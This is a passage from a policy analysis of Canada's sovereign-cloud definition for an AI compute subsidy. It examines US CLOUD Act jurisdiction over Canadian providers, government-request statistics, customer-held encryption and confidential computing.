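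Senator Katherine Hay also raised the issue in *Question Period* in 2026, telling the government's representative that sovereign infrastructure depends on ownership, control and legal jurisdiction as well as location. She asked what criteria would keep data in the planned AI data centres under Canadian control, and how the government was assessing the risks of foreign ownership and reach. ISED's new definition addresses foreign ownership but not foreign reach.

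The reply is even weaker for health data. The first call under the new rules is for health and the life sciences, and a patient's records are just as sensitive when a start-up holds them as when a ministry does. Dudoit and Labillois note that the framework doesn't cover the large amounts of data that provinces and territories manage, including health data. A start-up working with an Ontario hospital would therefore be using data outside the framework, on a private provider's machines, with a federal subsidy that has no conditions on foreign jurisdiction. Provincial health privacy laws would still apply to the records, but they don't remove an American court's power over the provider.

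This gap may come from how Ottawa makes its rules. Policy Options (2026), a public policy magazine, argued in April that Canada's two policy frameworks for digital sovereignty don't fully align. One of them, the Buy Canadian procurement policy of December 2025, is mainly about whom the government buys from. ISED's definition also starts from the supplier. That suits a programme meant to build an industry, but it makes it easy for officials to overlook what is in the files.

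A sensible answer to the reply would be to let the standard depend on the type of data. ISED could keep its general definition and set stricter requirements for providers in a call that involves patient records. Osler favoured a similar risk-based approach for Canada's AI strategy, without blanket restrictions, even though it defined data sovereignty as exclusive authority.

### The catch-22

Geist had made the core of his argument a year earlier, in a December 2025 column for *The Globe and Mail*. *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty* attacked the belief that spending on infrastructure would make Canada digitally sovereign. Governments like such spending, he wrote, because cutting cheques is easier than getting complex legislation through Parliament, and companies will line up for public money to make investments they would have made anyway. He also argued that data sovereignty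 takes more than Canadian servers or control by Canadian companies, so ISED's later ownership condition didn't answer his objection.

The catch-22 concerns who could supply a truly sovereign cloud. Smaller Canadian companies may have no presence in the United States and so be beyond the reach of its courts, but they lack the money to build a strong competitor and the expertise to keep it secure. Larger ones, especially telecommunications companies, might be able to build one, but Geist considers them as vulnerable to an American court order as their Silicon Valley competitors because of their deep ties to the United States.

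"As vulnerable" is probably too strong. An American company such as Amazon can't deny that American courts have jurisdiction over it. A Canadian telecommunications company might lose in court, but it can at least argue that its links to the United States are insufficient, or that a subsidiary in Oregon has no control over records in Kamloops.

The dilemma also assumes that size and American business go together. In Canada they often do, because a company that outgrows a market of about 40 million people tends to expand into the United States. Suppose the Access Fund's subsidy helps a small cloud company in Winnipeg grow big enough to open a data centre in Minneapolis. The company keeps its Canadian owners and board and its servers in Winnipeg, so its customers would probably still qualify for the 80 percent rate. But an American court may now be able to demand those customers' data, and the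 programme would have helped pay for the expansion that made this possible.

The small providers' lack of resources may matter less to the fund's current customers than Geist suggests. He was writing about a national alternative to the American giants, but a start-up with a C$1 million computing bill only needs a provider with enough suitable chips, which a small one may have.

According to the 2018 white paper, large cloud providers spend heavily on finding and repairing weaknesses, and can offer "a much stronger overall security posture" than government departments running their own machines. Geist makes a similar point about small Canadian providers. A health start-up that leaves Microsoft for a small Canadian cloud might lower its risk of an American court order but raise its risk of being hacked by criminals. ISED's four conditions don't help a buyer compare these risks.

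In the column, Geist's preferred remedy was for Canada to modernise its privacy laws, with penalties severe enough that a foreign court might narrow an order to avoid forcing a company to break them. He also asked why Canadians are so anxious for Canadian law to govern their data when that law protects them poorly. This is a fair question for the government's supporters, because a start-up that moves its records to a Canadian-owned provider gets more certainty about which country's law applies but does not get better legal protection.

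By the fall of 2026, Geist was applying the same scrutiny to Europe. Canada and the European Union had been negotiating a digital trade agreement since earlier in the year, and in September he thought they could conclude it that fall. In October, Geist (2026) asked readers of *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* to imagine Washington offering Canadian companies a chance at sensitive American government cloud contracts. The data centres, data and staff would have to be in the United States, the staff would have to be American citizens, and the deal would restrict the Canadian government's access to the data. Canadian police and security agencies would also have to give up any powers over cloud providers that conflicted with American rules. His subtitle made clear that he was referring to the conditions behind Canada's turn towards Europe.

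Conditions like these directly address foreign governments' access, which ISED's definition doesn't do. They also show that a country can have exclusive control only if other countries agree not to use powers they now exercise. Canada exercises such powers itself. Geist noted in the 2025 column that Canadian police obtained an order for data held by OVHcloud, a French company, because the company has a presence in Canada.

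Later that October, Geist gave a dinner speech on the subject, titled "Digital Sovereignty: Control, Choice, and Connection", to the staff and leadership of CANARIE and its thirteen provincial and territorial partners, which together operate Canada's national research and education network. He released the full speech on 19 October in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 279* (Geist, 2026), six weeks before he addressed the fund's new definition.

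The catch-22 also makes his criticism of the definition harder to act on. ISED could close the gap he found by adding a fifth condition, that a sovereign provider must have no significant links to a foreign country. By his own account, that would exclude the large Canadian companies best able to build a serious alternative and leave the small ones, which he doubts can afford to build one safely. Officials who wanted the subsidy to produce a strong Canadian industry soon would have had a good reason to rely on ownership and leave foreign links out of the definition.

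## The case that the risk is overstated and ownership rules are the wrong tool

Geist's catch-22 matters only if foreign court orders seriously endanger Canadian data and the only defence is a provider that foreign courts can't reach. Some lawyers, think tanks and trade groups doubt both claims. They say that American authorities rarely obtain business data that cloud providers store abroad, and that customers can lock a provider out of their files, whoever owns the provider. They agree with Geist that ownership doesn't determine who can get at the data, but they think the government's definition tests for the wrong thing, whereas he finds it incomplete.

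Several of those making this case have an interest in the outcome. ITIF, a Washington think tank, produced its April 2026 report through an Ottawa affiliate with financial support from Microsoft Canada, though it says the affiliate kept full editorial independence. Josh Tabish, who called the risks "in most cases, overstated" at the affiliate's August webinar, works for the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies. Osler, a law firm, doesn't say in its articles whether it acts for any cloud provider.

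Their opponents have interests too. According to *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026), Graeme Harrison told the same webinar that companies "now lining up to get money" from Ottawa had spent three years lobbying for this kind of talk about sovereignty. Harrison's company builds AI data centres in Calgary, so one might have expected him to join them.

### Osler's claim that there are no documented cases

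On 7 October 2025, Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* stated that there were "no documented cases" of foreign governments or police accessing Canadian enterprises' data in cloud services. By 10 December, Osler had changed this to "little or no evidence" and extended the claim to government data, without explaining the change. The later wording is more cautious because it doesn't rule out a few cases.

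Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025, the newest it has published, identify no Canadian customer, so they don't contradict the October claim. But they don't identify customers in any other country either. Osler concedes that providers' reports typically don't cover requests for data stored in Canada, so the lack of Canadian cases in them is weak evidence, and the worldwide numbers are better.

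Osler's legal argument is stronger. Osler says the CLOUD Act created no surveillance power and gives nobody unrestricted access to a provider's machines. American investigators need a warrant to get the contents of a file, and a judge must first find probable cause to believe the file holds evidence of a crime within US jurisdiction. The warrant must specify the data, and bulk collection isn't allowed. A provider can also ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant on the grounds that obeying it would break another country's law. Trade secrets, which worry many AI companies most, are seldom relevant to a criminal case.

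Amazon's cloud business, AWS, points to two further restraints in *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*. It says the US Justice Department advised prosecutors in 2017 to ask a company for its own data before going to its cloud provider. Since 2023, prosecutors have also needed approval from the department's international office before seeking an order for evidence they know is abroad. But these are department policies that a later administration could drop without asking Congress, so they may not be very reassuring to Canadians who have lost trust in Washington.

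Osler also cites the data rules that British Columbia and Nova Scotia adopted after the United States passed the Patriot Act in 2001. The rules restricted where public bodies could store personal information and who could access it. British Columbia removed the strictest of its rules in 2021 so that public bodies could "use modern tools". Osler concludes that the rules had become unsustainable, given how unlikely a foreign demand for public data was. The episode is good evidence that such rules are burdensome, but weaker evidence about today's risk, because the province made that judgement four years before the tariffs and the talk of a 51st state.

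### What the providers' figures show

The most detailed numbers come from Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, which appears twice a year. It separates consumers from enterprise customers, meaning businesses, governments and schools that buy Microsoft's cloud services. Since 2024 the enterprise figures have looked like this:

| Period | Police requests worldwide | Content disclosed | Of which to US law enforcement | Non-US customers whose content, stored outside the US, went to US law enforcement |
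|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January–June 2024 | 166 | 27 | 16 | 1 |
| Microsoft, July–December 2024 | 173 | 26 | 20 | 5 |
| Microsoft, January–June 2025 | 168 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| Microsoft, July–December 2025 | 190 | 45 | 31 | 3 |

The last column is the one relevant to Canada. It totals 14 customers in two years, a tiny number for a company of Microsoft's size. Two of the 14 were in the European Union or its close trading partners, and one of those two was a contractor for the US government. Microsoft doesn't say where the other twelve were, so it's unclear whether any were Canadian.

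European governments have had the same difficulty. In *Number of CLOUD Act requests*, a memo to the Dutch government, Jongen, Ramos and van Wengen (2022) couldn't tell whether 12 disclosures in providers' reports involved any EU resident's personal data.

The record looks even better for AI computing. Companies rent processing power through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, while their emails and documents are usually stored in Microsoft 365. Over the same two years, Microsoft reported only two disclosures of Azure customers' content to police worldwide. In one, the data belonged to a hacker who had broken into the customer's account, and the customer agreed to the disclosure. Investigators seem to want people's messages much more than training data.

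American investigators do use their power to obtain data stored abroad, mostly against individuals. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 5,587 demands from US law enforcement for consumers' data, including 115 warrants for content stored outside the United States. Enterprise customers are safer, partly because Microsoft tries to redirect investigators to them.

AWS reports that it has not disclosed to the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States since it began publishing the number of such disclosures in 2020.

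### What secrecy can hide

An obvious reply is that nobody can document access they never hear about. American courts often forbid a provider to tell the customer about an order. Microsoft's 2021 post *The need for legislative reform on secrecy orders* called this secrecy "routine". Malwarebytes' *Microsoft exec reveals “routine” secrecy orders from government investigators* reported that Microsoft alone received about 3,500 secrecy orders in one year. Google's *It’s time for more transparency around government data demands* said that some orders have covered the data of reputable organisations and some have lasted indefinitely.

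So a Canadian company could have lost data this way without knowing. But this kind of secrecy has less effect on the accuracy of the table above, because Microsoft can still include a case in its totals when a gag order stops it from telling the customer.

Microsoft's enterprise figures leave out national security demands, which it reports separately and only in broad ranges. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the US government can require a provider to hand over the communications of specific foreigners outside the United States. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received fewer than 500 FISA orders for content, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts, though one person can have several accounts. Microsoft doesn't say how many belonged to businesses or to Canadians, and US law bars it from ever disclosing that a particular order exists.

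The sceptics' evidence is weakest on foreign intelligence surveillance. Osler is right that the CLOUD Act created no surveillance power, but the United States already had one under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). When Canadian officials studied the public cloud in 2018, they worried about that power more than about criminal warrants. Microsoft says the main FISA programme can't be used for industrial espionage or to give American businesses an advantage, but that limit comes from a presidential directive, which a president can change.

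On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The questions concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body for French schools, town halls and other public offices, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. He said he could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

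Microsoft's answer only describes how the law works, though press coverage treated it as a confession. Any company under the jurisdiction of American courts would have to give the same answer, including a Canadian-owned one with a data centre in Virginia. The answer doesn't show how often Microsoft is compelled to hand over data.

A second French inquiry, in the National Assembly, did ask how often this happens. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records the sworn answers that Microsoft, Google and AWS gave on 13 May. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said that Microsoft had never handed over data from European public administrations, and that there had been one case involving a private company in three years. She didn't say whether she meant France or all of Europe, but she probably meant France, because Microsoft's own reports count two European customers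 in 2025 alone.

AWS repeated its figure of zero and said it included secret demands. Google's representative said American law let the company publish FISA figures only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff knew nothing more precise. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, couldn't see how a company could give an exact count of orders it must keep secret. He added that if the exact counts were right, the two American laws would serve no purpose. His doubt about the counts is reasonable, but his argument about the laws is less so, because the CLOUD Act could be very useful against individual suspects and still rarely be used to obtain a company's files abroad.

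The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, raised a harder problem for the sceptics when she observed that legal tools meant for fighting terrorism had been used to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court. The figure of fourteen customers in two years is a fair guide to what to expect from ordinary criminal investigations next year, but a poor guide to what a government might do with the same powers in a serious quarrel with Canada. For a start-up with a tumour-detection model, I would put most weight on the ordinary record, which is reassuring, but a department negotiating tariffs has more reason to consider how those powers might be used in a quarrel.

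### ITIF's four kinds of control

Even a serious risk wouldn't show that ownership is the right protection. ITIF argues that it isn't, by dividing control over a cloud service into four kinds:

- Technical control is about who can read the data, which depends on who holds the encryption keys and who can log in.
- Operational control is about who can administer the machines, and whether anyone checks what the administrators do.
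- Legal control is about how the provider must respond when a court or government demands data, and whether it can fight the demand.
- Structural control is about whether the customer can take its data and software elsewhere.

ISED's definition covers part of this. It rules out an American parent company, which helps with legal control, and its "decision-making authority" requirement may help with operational control. None of the four conditions covers encryption keys or a customer's freedom to leave. A Toronto provider could therefore hold all its customers' keys, keep no record of what its engineers open, make it very hard to leave, and still qualify for the 80 percent rate. A Microsoft customer in Montreal who held its own keys would get 50 percent, although its stored files might be much harder for an American court to read.

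A weakness in any one kind of control can expose data, but ITIF thinks very few systems need the strictest version of all four, and it names those for defence, intelligence and classified government work. Most companies depend on foreign software, suppliers and customers, and a sealed Canadian cloud would break those connections and cost more. ITIF accepts that especially sensitive records may justify separate, tighter rules. That exception could cover the patient records in the fund's first call.

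Balsillie Papers (2026) also holds that digital sovereignty doesn't depend on the provider's nationality alone, but it sets a stricter standard than ITIF, which would accept an arrangement where foreign courts can't read the data. Balsillie Papers would accept foreign providers in principle, but only if they were anchored in Canada and subject exclusively to Canadian law on access to data. An ordinary American subsidiary fails that test however good its encryption is, because a foreign court would still have authority over the data.

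ITIF's other main criticism is that "sovereign cloud" policies mix security with industrial policy. Security requires isolation and tight restrictions, while a commercial cloud needs to connect easily with other software, so a system built for one purpose tends to serve the other badly. On industrial policy, ITIF says that clouds get cheaper and better with scale, which Canada lacks, and that Canadian companies can earn money from AI without owning the data centres. It compares this to GPS, which Canadian banks, airlines and emergency services rely on even though Canada doesn't own it.

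ITIF's argument applies only partly to the Access Fund. ITIF was writing seven months before ISED published its definition, and mainly about the government's purchases for its own systems. The fund openly aims to help Canadian providers grow, and ownership is a sensible test for that. The problem is the word "sovereign", which suggests to a hospital or a start-up that the higher subsidy also comes with more protection. If ISED had called it the Canadian-owned rate, most of ITIF's security argument would not have applied.

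ITIF also compares foreign court orders with the cyberattacks Canada already suffers. Hackers linked to China compromised at least 20 federal networks in four years. Stolen passwords and badly configured systems let intruders in, and Canadian ownership fixes neither. This is a good reason to spend on security first. The comparison is less fair as a measure of how often each happens, because victims and security agencies look for break-ins and often publicise them, while the law can keep court orders secret.

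### Encryption with keys the customer holds

The sceptics' practical alternative is to make sure the provider has nothing readable to give. For stored files it works like this:

1. The start-up generates a key on its own equipment and encrypts the hospital scans before uploading them.
2. The provider stores the scrambled files. The key stays with the start-up, or with a separate company that the start-up trusts.
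3. When the start-up needs a scan, it downloads the scrambled file and decrypts it on its own machine.
4. If an American court orders the provider to produce the scans, the provider can hand over only the scrambled files.

The provider would still have information to disclose, such as the customer's name, billing details, the internet addresses the customer connected from, and the size and date of each file. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft had to give police this sort of non-content data in 49 enterprise cases, more than the 45 in which it gave content.

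Osler notes that the US CLOUD Act neither requires providers to decrypt data nor stops them from offering encryption that the customer controls. De Bilbao told the French inquiry that Microsoft can't supply data when the customer keeps the encryption keys in its own vault.

Buyers have to read the terms carefully, though, because "customer-managed" keys can sit in the provider's own key service, where the customer decides how the keys are used but the provider runs the service. At the French hearing, AWS described both this arrangement and one in which an outside company such as Thales stores the keys. Outside storage gives more protection against an order to the provider, but it also adds risk for the customer, since a start-up that loses its only key can no longer read its scans. And if the start-up has an office in Boston, an American court may order it directly to produce the scans.

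Canadian law could also weaken the protection. According to Lowey, Tabish complained in August that Ottawa was promoting encryption while pushing Bill C-22. He said the bill threatened to weaken encryption and would build interception capabilities into cloud and AI providers' networks.

For AI computing, the procedure fails at the third step because the start-up can't train the model on its own machines and has to decrypt the scans on the provider's. During training, which lasts days, the readable scans and the partly trained model are in the memory of a computer the provider controls. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for training large models.

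### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap in hardware. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the provider's administrators and ordinary software can't read. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer requests proof of what the chip is running. The chip returns a statement signed with a secret key that its maker built in, a step called attestation. If the signature is valid and the software is what the customer expected, the customer sends the decryption key to the protected area, where the data is processed. The results leave in encrypted form.

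AWS makes a related promise that it designed Nitro, the system underneath its rented machines, so that its own operators can't reach customers' work. An outside security firm, NCC Group, has checked the design, but customers still have to trust AWS, which builds and updates the system.

The protection slows some jobs more than others. Chrapek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced the amount of work language models did on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, by 4 to 8 percent. The loss shrank as the jobs got larger. Buying enough extra computing to make up for it would add about C$42,000 to C$87,000 to a C$1 million bill, since the customer would need 1/0.96 to 1/0.92 times as much. That is small compared with the extra amount a Canadian-owned provider could charge under the 80 percent rate.

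Training on several chips at once can slow down far more, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and each exchange has to be encrypted on the way out and decrypted on arrival. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, tested four protected chips and found that each training step took eight times as long on average, and over 41 times as long in the worst case. Few start-ups would accept that. Nvidia designed its newer Blackwell chips to protect these exchanges in hardware, which should greatly reduce the slowdown.

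The protection also has known weaknesses. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use, and others need physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues used equipment costing under US$1,000 to monitor the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret attestation keys from Intel machines. With these keys, an unprotected machine could pass as protected, including to customers of Nvidia's confidential computing. They also recovered signing keys that software was using inside the protected area of AMD machines. Chipmakers generally exclude such physical attacks from the protection they promise.

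That exclusion is reasonable for most uses because data centres have locks and guards, but here the provider under a court order controls access to the building. Confidential computing still makes access to the data much harder, because handing over an existing file is routine, while attacking its own hardware to get at a customer's scans would be an extraordinary thing for a provider to do. The technology also moves some of the customer's trust from the cloud provider to the chipmaker, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies.

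## When a US court can reach data held by a Canadian company

Encryption and protected chips matter only if someone can force a provider to hand over data. Under the CLOUD Act, an American court can do this only if it has jurisdiction over the company and the company has possession, custody or control of the records. A Winnipeg cloud company with no American business fully controls its customers' files, but an American court has no jurisdiction over it. A sales company in Chicago is clearly within the court's jurisdiction, but may be unable to access files that its Canadian parent keeps in Winnipeg.

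### The dispute over Microsoft's Irish servers

In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but not the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland and that investigators should ask the Irish authorities for help. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

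A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. American courts presume that a statute doesn't apply abroad unless Congress makes clear that it does (Bernier, 2026, *Clarifying The Law On Digital And AI Sovereignty*). The Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governed the warrant, didn't mention foreign servers. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress enacted the CLOUD Act on 23 March 2018, before the justices ruled. The justices dropped the case in April because the new law had settled it.

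The central rule, the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2713*, requires a provider to preserve or disclose the customer records it controls, whether they are "located within or outside of the United States". The rule makes no distinction based on who owns the provider or where it has its head office. A related section, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, expressly lets foreign providers contest some orders, so Congress evidently expected them to receive some. Geist is therefore right that ownership doesn't determine whether a US court can reach a company's data.

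A 2016 court decision protected data on foreign servers from US warrants, but Congress removed that protection through the CLOUD Act. The US government maintains that very little changed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department announces publication white paper CLOUD Act* correctly states that the rule restored the practice from before the decision and didn't change which providers are subject to US jurisdiction. If a US court has jurisdiction over a provider, ISED's requirement to keep data in Canada doesn't protect that data from a warrant.

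### What the law covers and what investigators need

The law applies to two kinds of business. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as email and phone companies do. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. In 1986 that meant companies that processed other firms' payrolls on a mainframe, but the description also fits companies that rent out AI chips.

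For remote computing, the law covers both the files customers upload and the material the provider's computers create by processing them. If a start-up uploads hospital scans and trains a model on them, an order could apparently cover the model as well as the scans. These rules don't apply to a hospital that runs its own servers, because it isn't offering computing to the public, but a court with power over the hospital could still subpoena its records.

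The type of order depends on what investigators want:

| What investigators want | What they need | Must they notify the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of files | A warrant, based on probable cause | No |
| The contents of files, without a warrant | A subpoena, or a court order based on specific facts showing that the files matter to a criminal investigation | Yes, though they can get permission to delay it |
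| Other records of how a customer used the service | A warrant, or a court order based on the same kind of facts | No |
| Name, address, connection times, network address and payment details | A subpoena | No |

The route without a warrant, which applies to remote computing services and some older messages, complicates Osler's assurance that investigators need a warrant for content. Osler describes the usual practice correctly. A federal appeals court decided in 2010 that the US Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and the Justice Department has generally obtained warrants since. But the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the same constitutional protection didn't cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A Canadian start-up with no American ties may therefore be relying more on the department's practice than on a constitutional right.

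Investigators can also tell a provider, without a judge's approval, to keep a copy of a customer's records for 90 days while they seek an order, and can extend this for another 90 days.

### Whether the court has jurisdiction over the company

American courts recognise two kinds of jurisdiction over companies. General jurisdiction covers any dispute involving a company that is "at home" where the court sits, which normally means it is incorporated or has its head office there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are at home in the United States, so an order to one of them can concern customers anywhere. Canadian-owned companies are almost never at home there. The online shopping company Shopify might be an exception, because its February 2025 filing with American regulators listed New York as a principal executive office alongside Ottawa.

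Specific jurisdiction is narrower. The company must have deliberately done business in the United States, and the case must be connected to that business. The Supreme Court set the basic test in 1945, requiring enough "minimum contacts" to make it fair for the court to exercise power over an outsider.

Many ordinary activities can count as contacts with the United States. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Appleton, 2026), a report for the Balsillie School of International Affairs, lists regular dealings with American customers, advertising aimed at Americans, contracts under American law and repeated payments through American banks. An article in the National Law Review adds owning property in the United States and selling goods that the seller expects to end up there. A company doesn't need an American office, but one bank account probably wouldn't be enough for an order about a customer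 unconnected to that account.

Federal courts can often count a company's contacts with the whole country, while state courts count only those with their own state. A Canadian cloud company with five customers in each of the 50 states might have too few in Oregon for an Oregon state court to have jurisdiction over it, but a federal court could count all 250.

Cases about banks show why it matters whether a company's US contacts are connected to the investigation. In 2014, in a lawsuit over counterfeit Gucci goods, a federal appeals court held that Bank of China's New York branches didn't make it "at home" there, so the branches alone couldn't justify an order for records in China. The lower court later found that it had specific jurisdiction because the bank had moved the counterfeiters' money through an account in New York. In 2019, another appeals court upheld fines against three Chinese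 banks that had refused to produce records. One had no American branch, but it kept accounts at American banks, and the investigation was about money that had passed through those accounts.

A Canadian cloud company's exposure to US courts depends on the investigation as well as on the company. Suppose the company has some customers in Maine. If US prosecutors were investigating a Canadian who had used its servers to defraud people there, they could point to a connection between the crime and the company's American business. They would have a harder time getting a Toronto start-up's hospital scans from the same company for a case with no link to that business.

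Lawyers disagree about how much these limits protect foreign companies. Appleton reports that the US Justice Department maintains that jurisdiction over foreign providers is "strictly constrained" by the Constitution's guarantee of due process. He considers this misleading, citing the legal scholar Tim Cochrane, who doubts that the guarantee meaningfully restricts jurisdiction here, partly because it's unclear whether foreign companies are entitled to it. Appleton also notes that two Supreme Court justices have questioned whether the 1945 test suits modern commerce.

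The Supreme Court has since strengthened that side of the argument, holding in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (June 2025) that federal courts don't face the same due process limits as state courts. But Congress had passed a law specifically to bring the Palestinian organisations in that case before American courts. The CLOUD Act contains nothing similar, and the Justice Department itself says the act left jurisdiction unchanged. Appleton is probably right that the Constitution protects foreign companies less than the department implies, but he goes too far in treating routine American business as almost enough by itself to establish jurisdiction. Osler is more careful, warning that a company with American subsidiaries, offices, employees, customers or infrastructure "may" be subject to American courts.

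### Whether the company controls the records

If the Canadian company operates in the United States directly rather than through a subsidiary, control is easy to show. In the 1980s, American prosecutors served subpoenas on the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia for records at its branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. The courts enforced the subpoenas and fined the bank about US$1.8 million in the Cayman case. Although the bank was Canadian-owned and the records were outside the United States, the Miami office and the island branches were parts of one company.

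Large companies more often set up a separate American subsidiary, and then the court has to decide whether one company controls the other's records. The law has no clear definition of "possession, custody, or control". According to *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), a law journal article, this uncertainty may lead cautious investigators to use slower requests between governments and bolder ones to demand more than the law entitles them to.

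American courts have interpreted "control" in two main ways, mostly in civil lawsuits. Some find control only if the company has a legal right to obtain the records, while others find it if the company can get them in practice. In 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states applied the stricter reading to the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand. It refused to make the firm get documents from its Swiss affiliate, because the firm had no legal right to them. Courts in New York have often accepted practical ability as enough.

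Suppose an engineer at a Canadian cloud company's Boston subsidiary has an administrator password for the servers in Halifax. A court that looks at practical ability could decide that the subsidiary controls the Halifax files, but a court that requires a legal right might disagree if the parent's rules allow the engineer to use the password only for repairs. If the subsidiary's staff have no access at all, prosecutors have a weak case under either test.

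It also matters which company owns the other. An order to an American parent will usually reach its Canadian subsidiary's data, because a parent can normally tell its subsidiary to hand over files. A subsidiary can't give its parent orders, but Osler notes that American police can still serve the US company and demand data that a foreign parent or affiliate holds. Whether the US company controls that data is then a question of fact. Appleton writes that courts have "consistently" looked past the separation between companies when the one before them could get the data in practice, but the court in the 1999 decision did not.

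A Canadian provider can reduce its exposure to American court orders by putting its American business in a separate company and denying that company's staff access to Canadian systems. This doesn't help if the Canadian parent itself does enough business in the United States, because an American court could then make an order against the parent directly.

### Four providers compared

The difference between ISED's test and the American one is easier to see with four invented companies. All are incorporated in Canada and keep their machines and their customers' data there:

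- Red River Cloud, in Winnipeg, belongs to Canadians and has no business in the United States.
- Fundy Cloud, in Halifax, belongs to Canadians and has a subsidiary in Maine that serves American customers.
- Evergreen Canada is the subsidiary of a cloud company in Seattle.
- Rhine Canada is the subsidiary of a German cloud company. Neither it nor its parent does business in the United States.

The table sets each provider's maximum subsidy rate beside its likely exposure:

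| Provider | Subsidy | Does a US court have jurisdiction? | Does a company within its power control the data? | Likely exposure to US orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red River Cloud | 80% | Almost certainly not | No | Very low |
| Fundy Cloud | 80% | Over the Maine subsidiary, and possibly over the Halifax parent | Depends on the subsidiary's access, or on the parent's own American business | Uncertain, from low to high |
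| Evergreen Canada | 50% | Yes, over the Seattle parent | Almost certainly | High |
| Rhine Canada | 50% | Almost certainly not | No | Very low |

On a C$1 million bill, the government would pay C$300,000 more for a customer of Fundy than for a customer of Rhine, although Fundy is more exposed to American courts. Ownership is therefore an unreliable guide to that exposure, as Geist argues.

But the definition does give the lower rate to Evergreen, which is by far the most exposed. This matters because companies like Evergreen dominate the market. Appleton cites a government estimate that over 80 percent of Canadian cloud services rely on foreign infrastructure. A company like Rhine, with a foreign parent and no American business, is much rarer. Even the French provider OVHcloud, which has data centres in Canada, sells cloud services in the United States.

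Rhine is also subject to foreign control, since a German court could have power over its parent and might order the parent to obtain Canadian files. A Canadian who worries mainly about the US government might prefer Rhine to Fundy, but one who wants only Canadian courts to have power over the data would have to choose Red River.

The risk to a customer also depends on how often American investigators ask for data. The providers' figures suggest that investigators rarely seek business data stored abroad, even from companies like Evergreen. For most start-ups, Fundy's uncertain exposure to US courts probably matters less than its prices and security.

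American police can still seek Red River's files through the legal assistance treaty between Canada and the United States. But Canadian officials review each request and can refuse it. Where the law requires it, a Canadian court decides whether to order the provider to produce the data. Canada usually sets conditions on how the Americans use the evidence.

### Bell, Telus and other Canadian companies

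Fundy has real counterparts. Appleton used company filings and reports to list the American ties of several large Canadian companies. Bell is the best example among companies that sell AI computing. Its parent, BCE, paid about C$5 billion for Ziply Fiber, which operates in Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Montana. Bell is also working with Saskatchewan's government on a C$12 billion AI data centre near Regina, according to HCAMag's *Ottawa announces Canada’s Responsible Data Centre Development Principles*.

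Appleton concludes that BCE's American operations "almost certainly" give American courts jurisdiction. Those courts certainly have jurisdiction over Ziply, but Ziply's business doesn't automatically count as Bell's, because American courts usually treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies. To get a customer's files from Regina, prosecutors would have to show that Ziply controls the files or that the Bell company running the data centre has enough American business of its own. All four states where Ziply operates fall under the appeals court that took the stricter view of control in 1999. That may not help Bell much, since federal prosecutors can apply for a warrant in another district if its courts have jurisdiction over the crime they are investigating.

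Telus, which runs an AI data centre in Rimouski, Quebec, has a larger American workforce. One subsidiary, headquartered in Las Vegas, has over 1,600 employees, and in May 2025 Telus also bought Gerent, an American software consultancy. Telus's digital division handles customer service and labels AI training data for large American technology companies. Prosecutors would have a good argument that the American subsidiary controls the data in Rimouski if staff in Las Vegas also helped run the computers there, but a much weaker one if the two businesses use separate systems.

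Rogers is a harder case for Appleton. He finds no American subsidiary, employees or directly served customers, so he relies on its New York Stock Exchange listing, its commercial ties to American suppliers and banks, and the roughly 45 percent of its shares that American institutions hold. Rogers chose to list in New York, which gives some support for US jurisdiction, especially in a dispute about its shares. The institutional holdings are much weaker evidence of what Rogers itself has done in the United States, because the investors chose to buy the shares. Neither the listing nor the shareholdings have an obvious connection to a Canadian customer's files.

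Shopify has much deeper ties to the United States. In 2024 its merchants sold US$292.3 billion of goods, and Shopify processed 57 percent of that, or about US$167 billion, in the United States. It has around 900 employees in San Francisco and New York. Shopify isn't competing to sell AI computing under the Access Fund, but it shows how exposed a successful Canadian technology company can become to American jurisdiction while keeping its head office in Ottawa.

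A hospital considering Bell or Telus should ask which company runs the servers and who can log in from the United States.

### How a provider can contest an order

A provider that receives an American order can argue that it is outside the court's jurisdiction or doesn't control the records. It can also ask the court to cancel or narrow some orders because they cover an unusually large amount of data or would be too burdensome.

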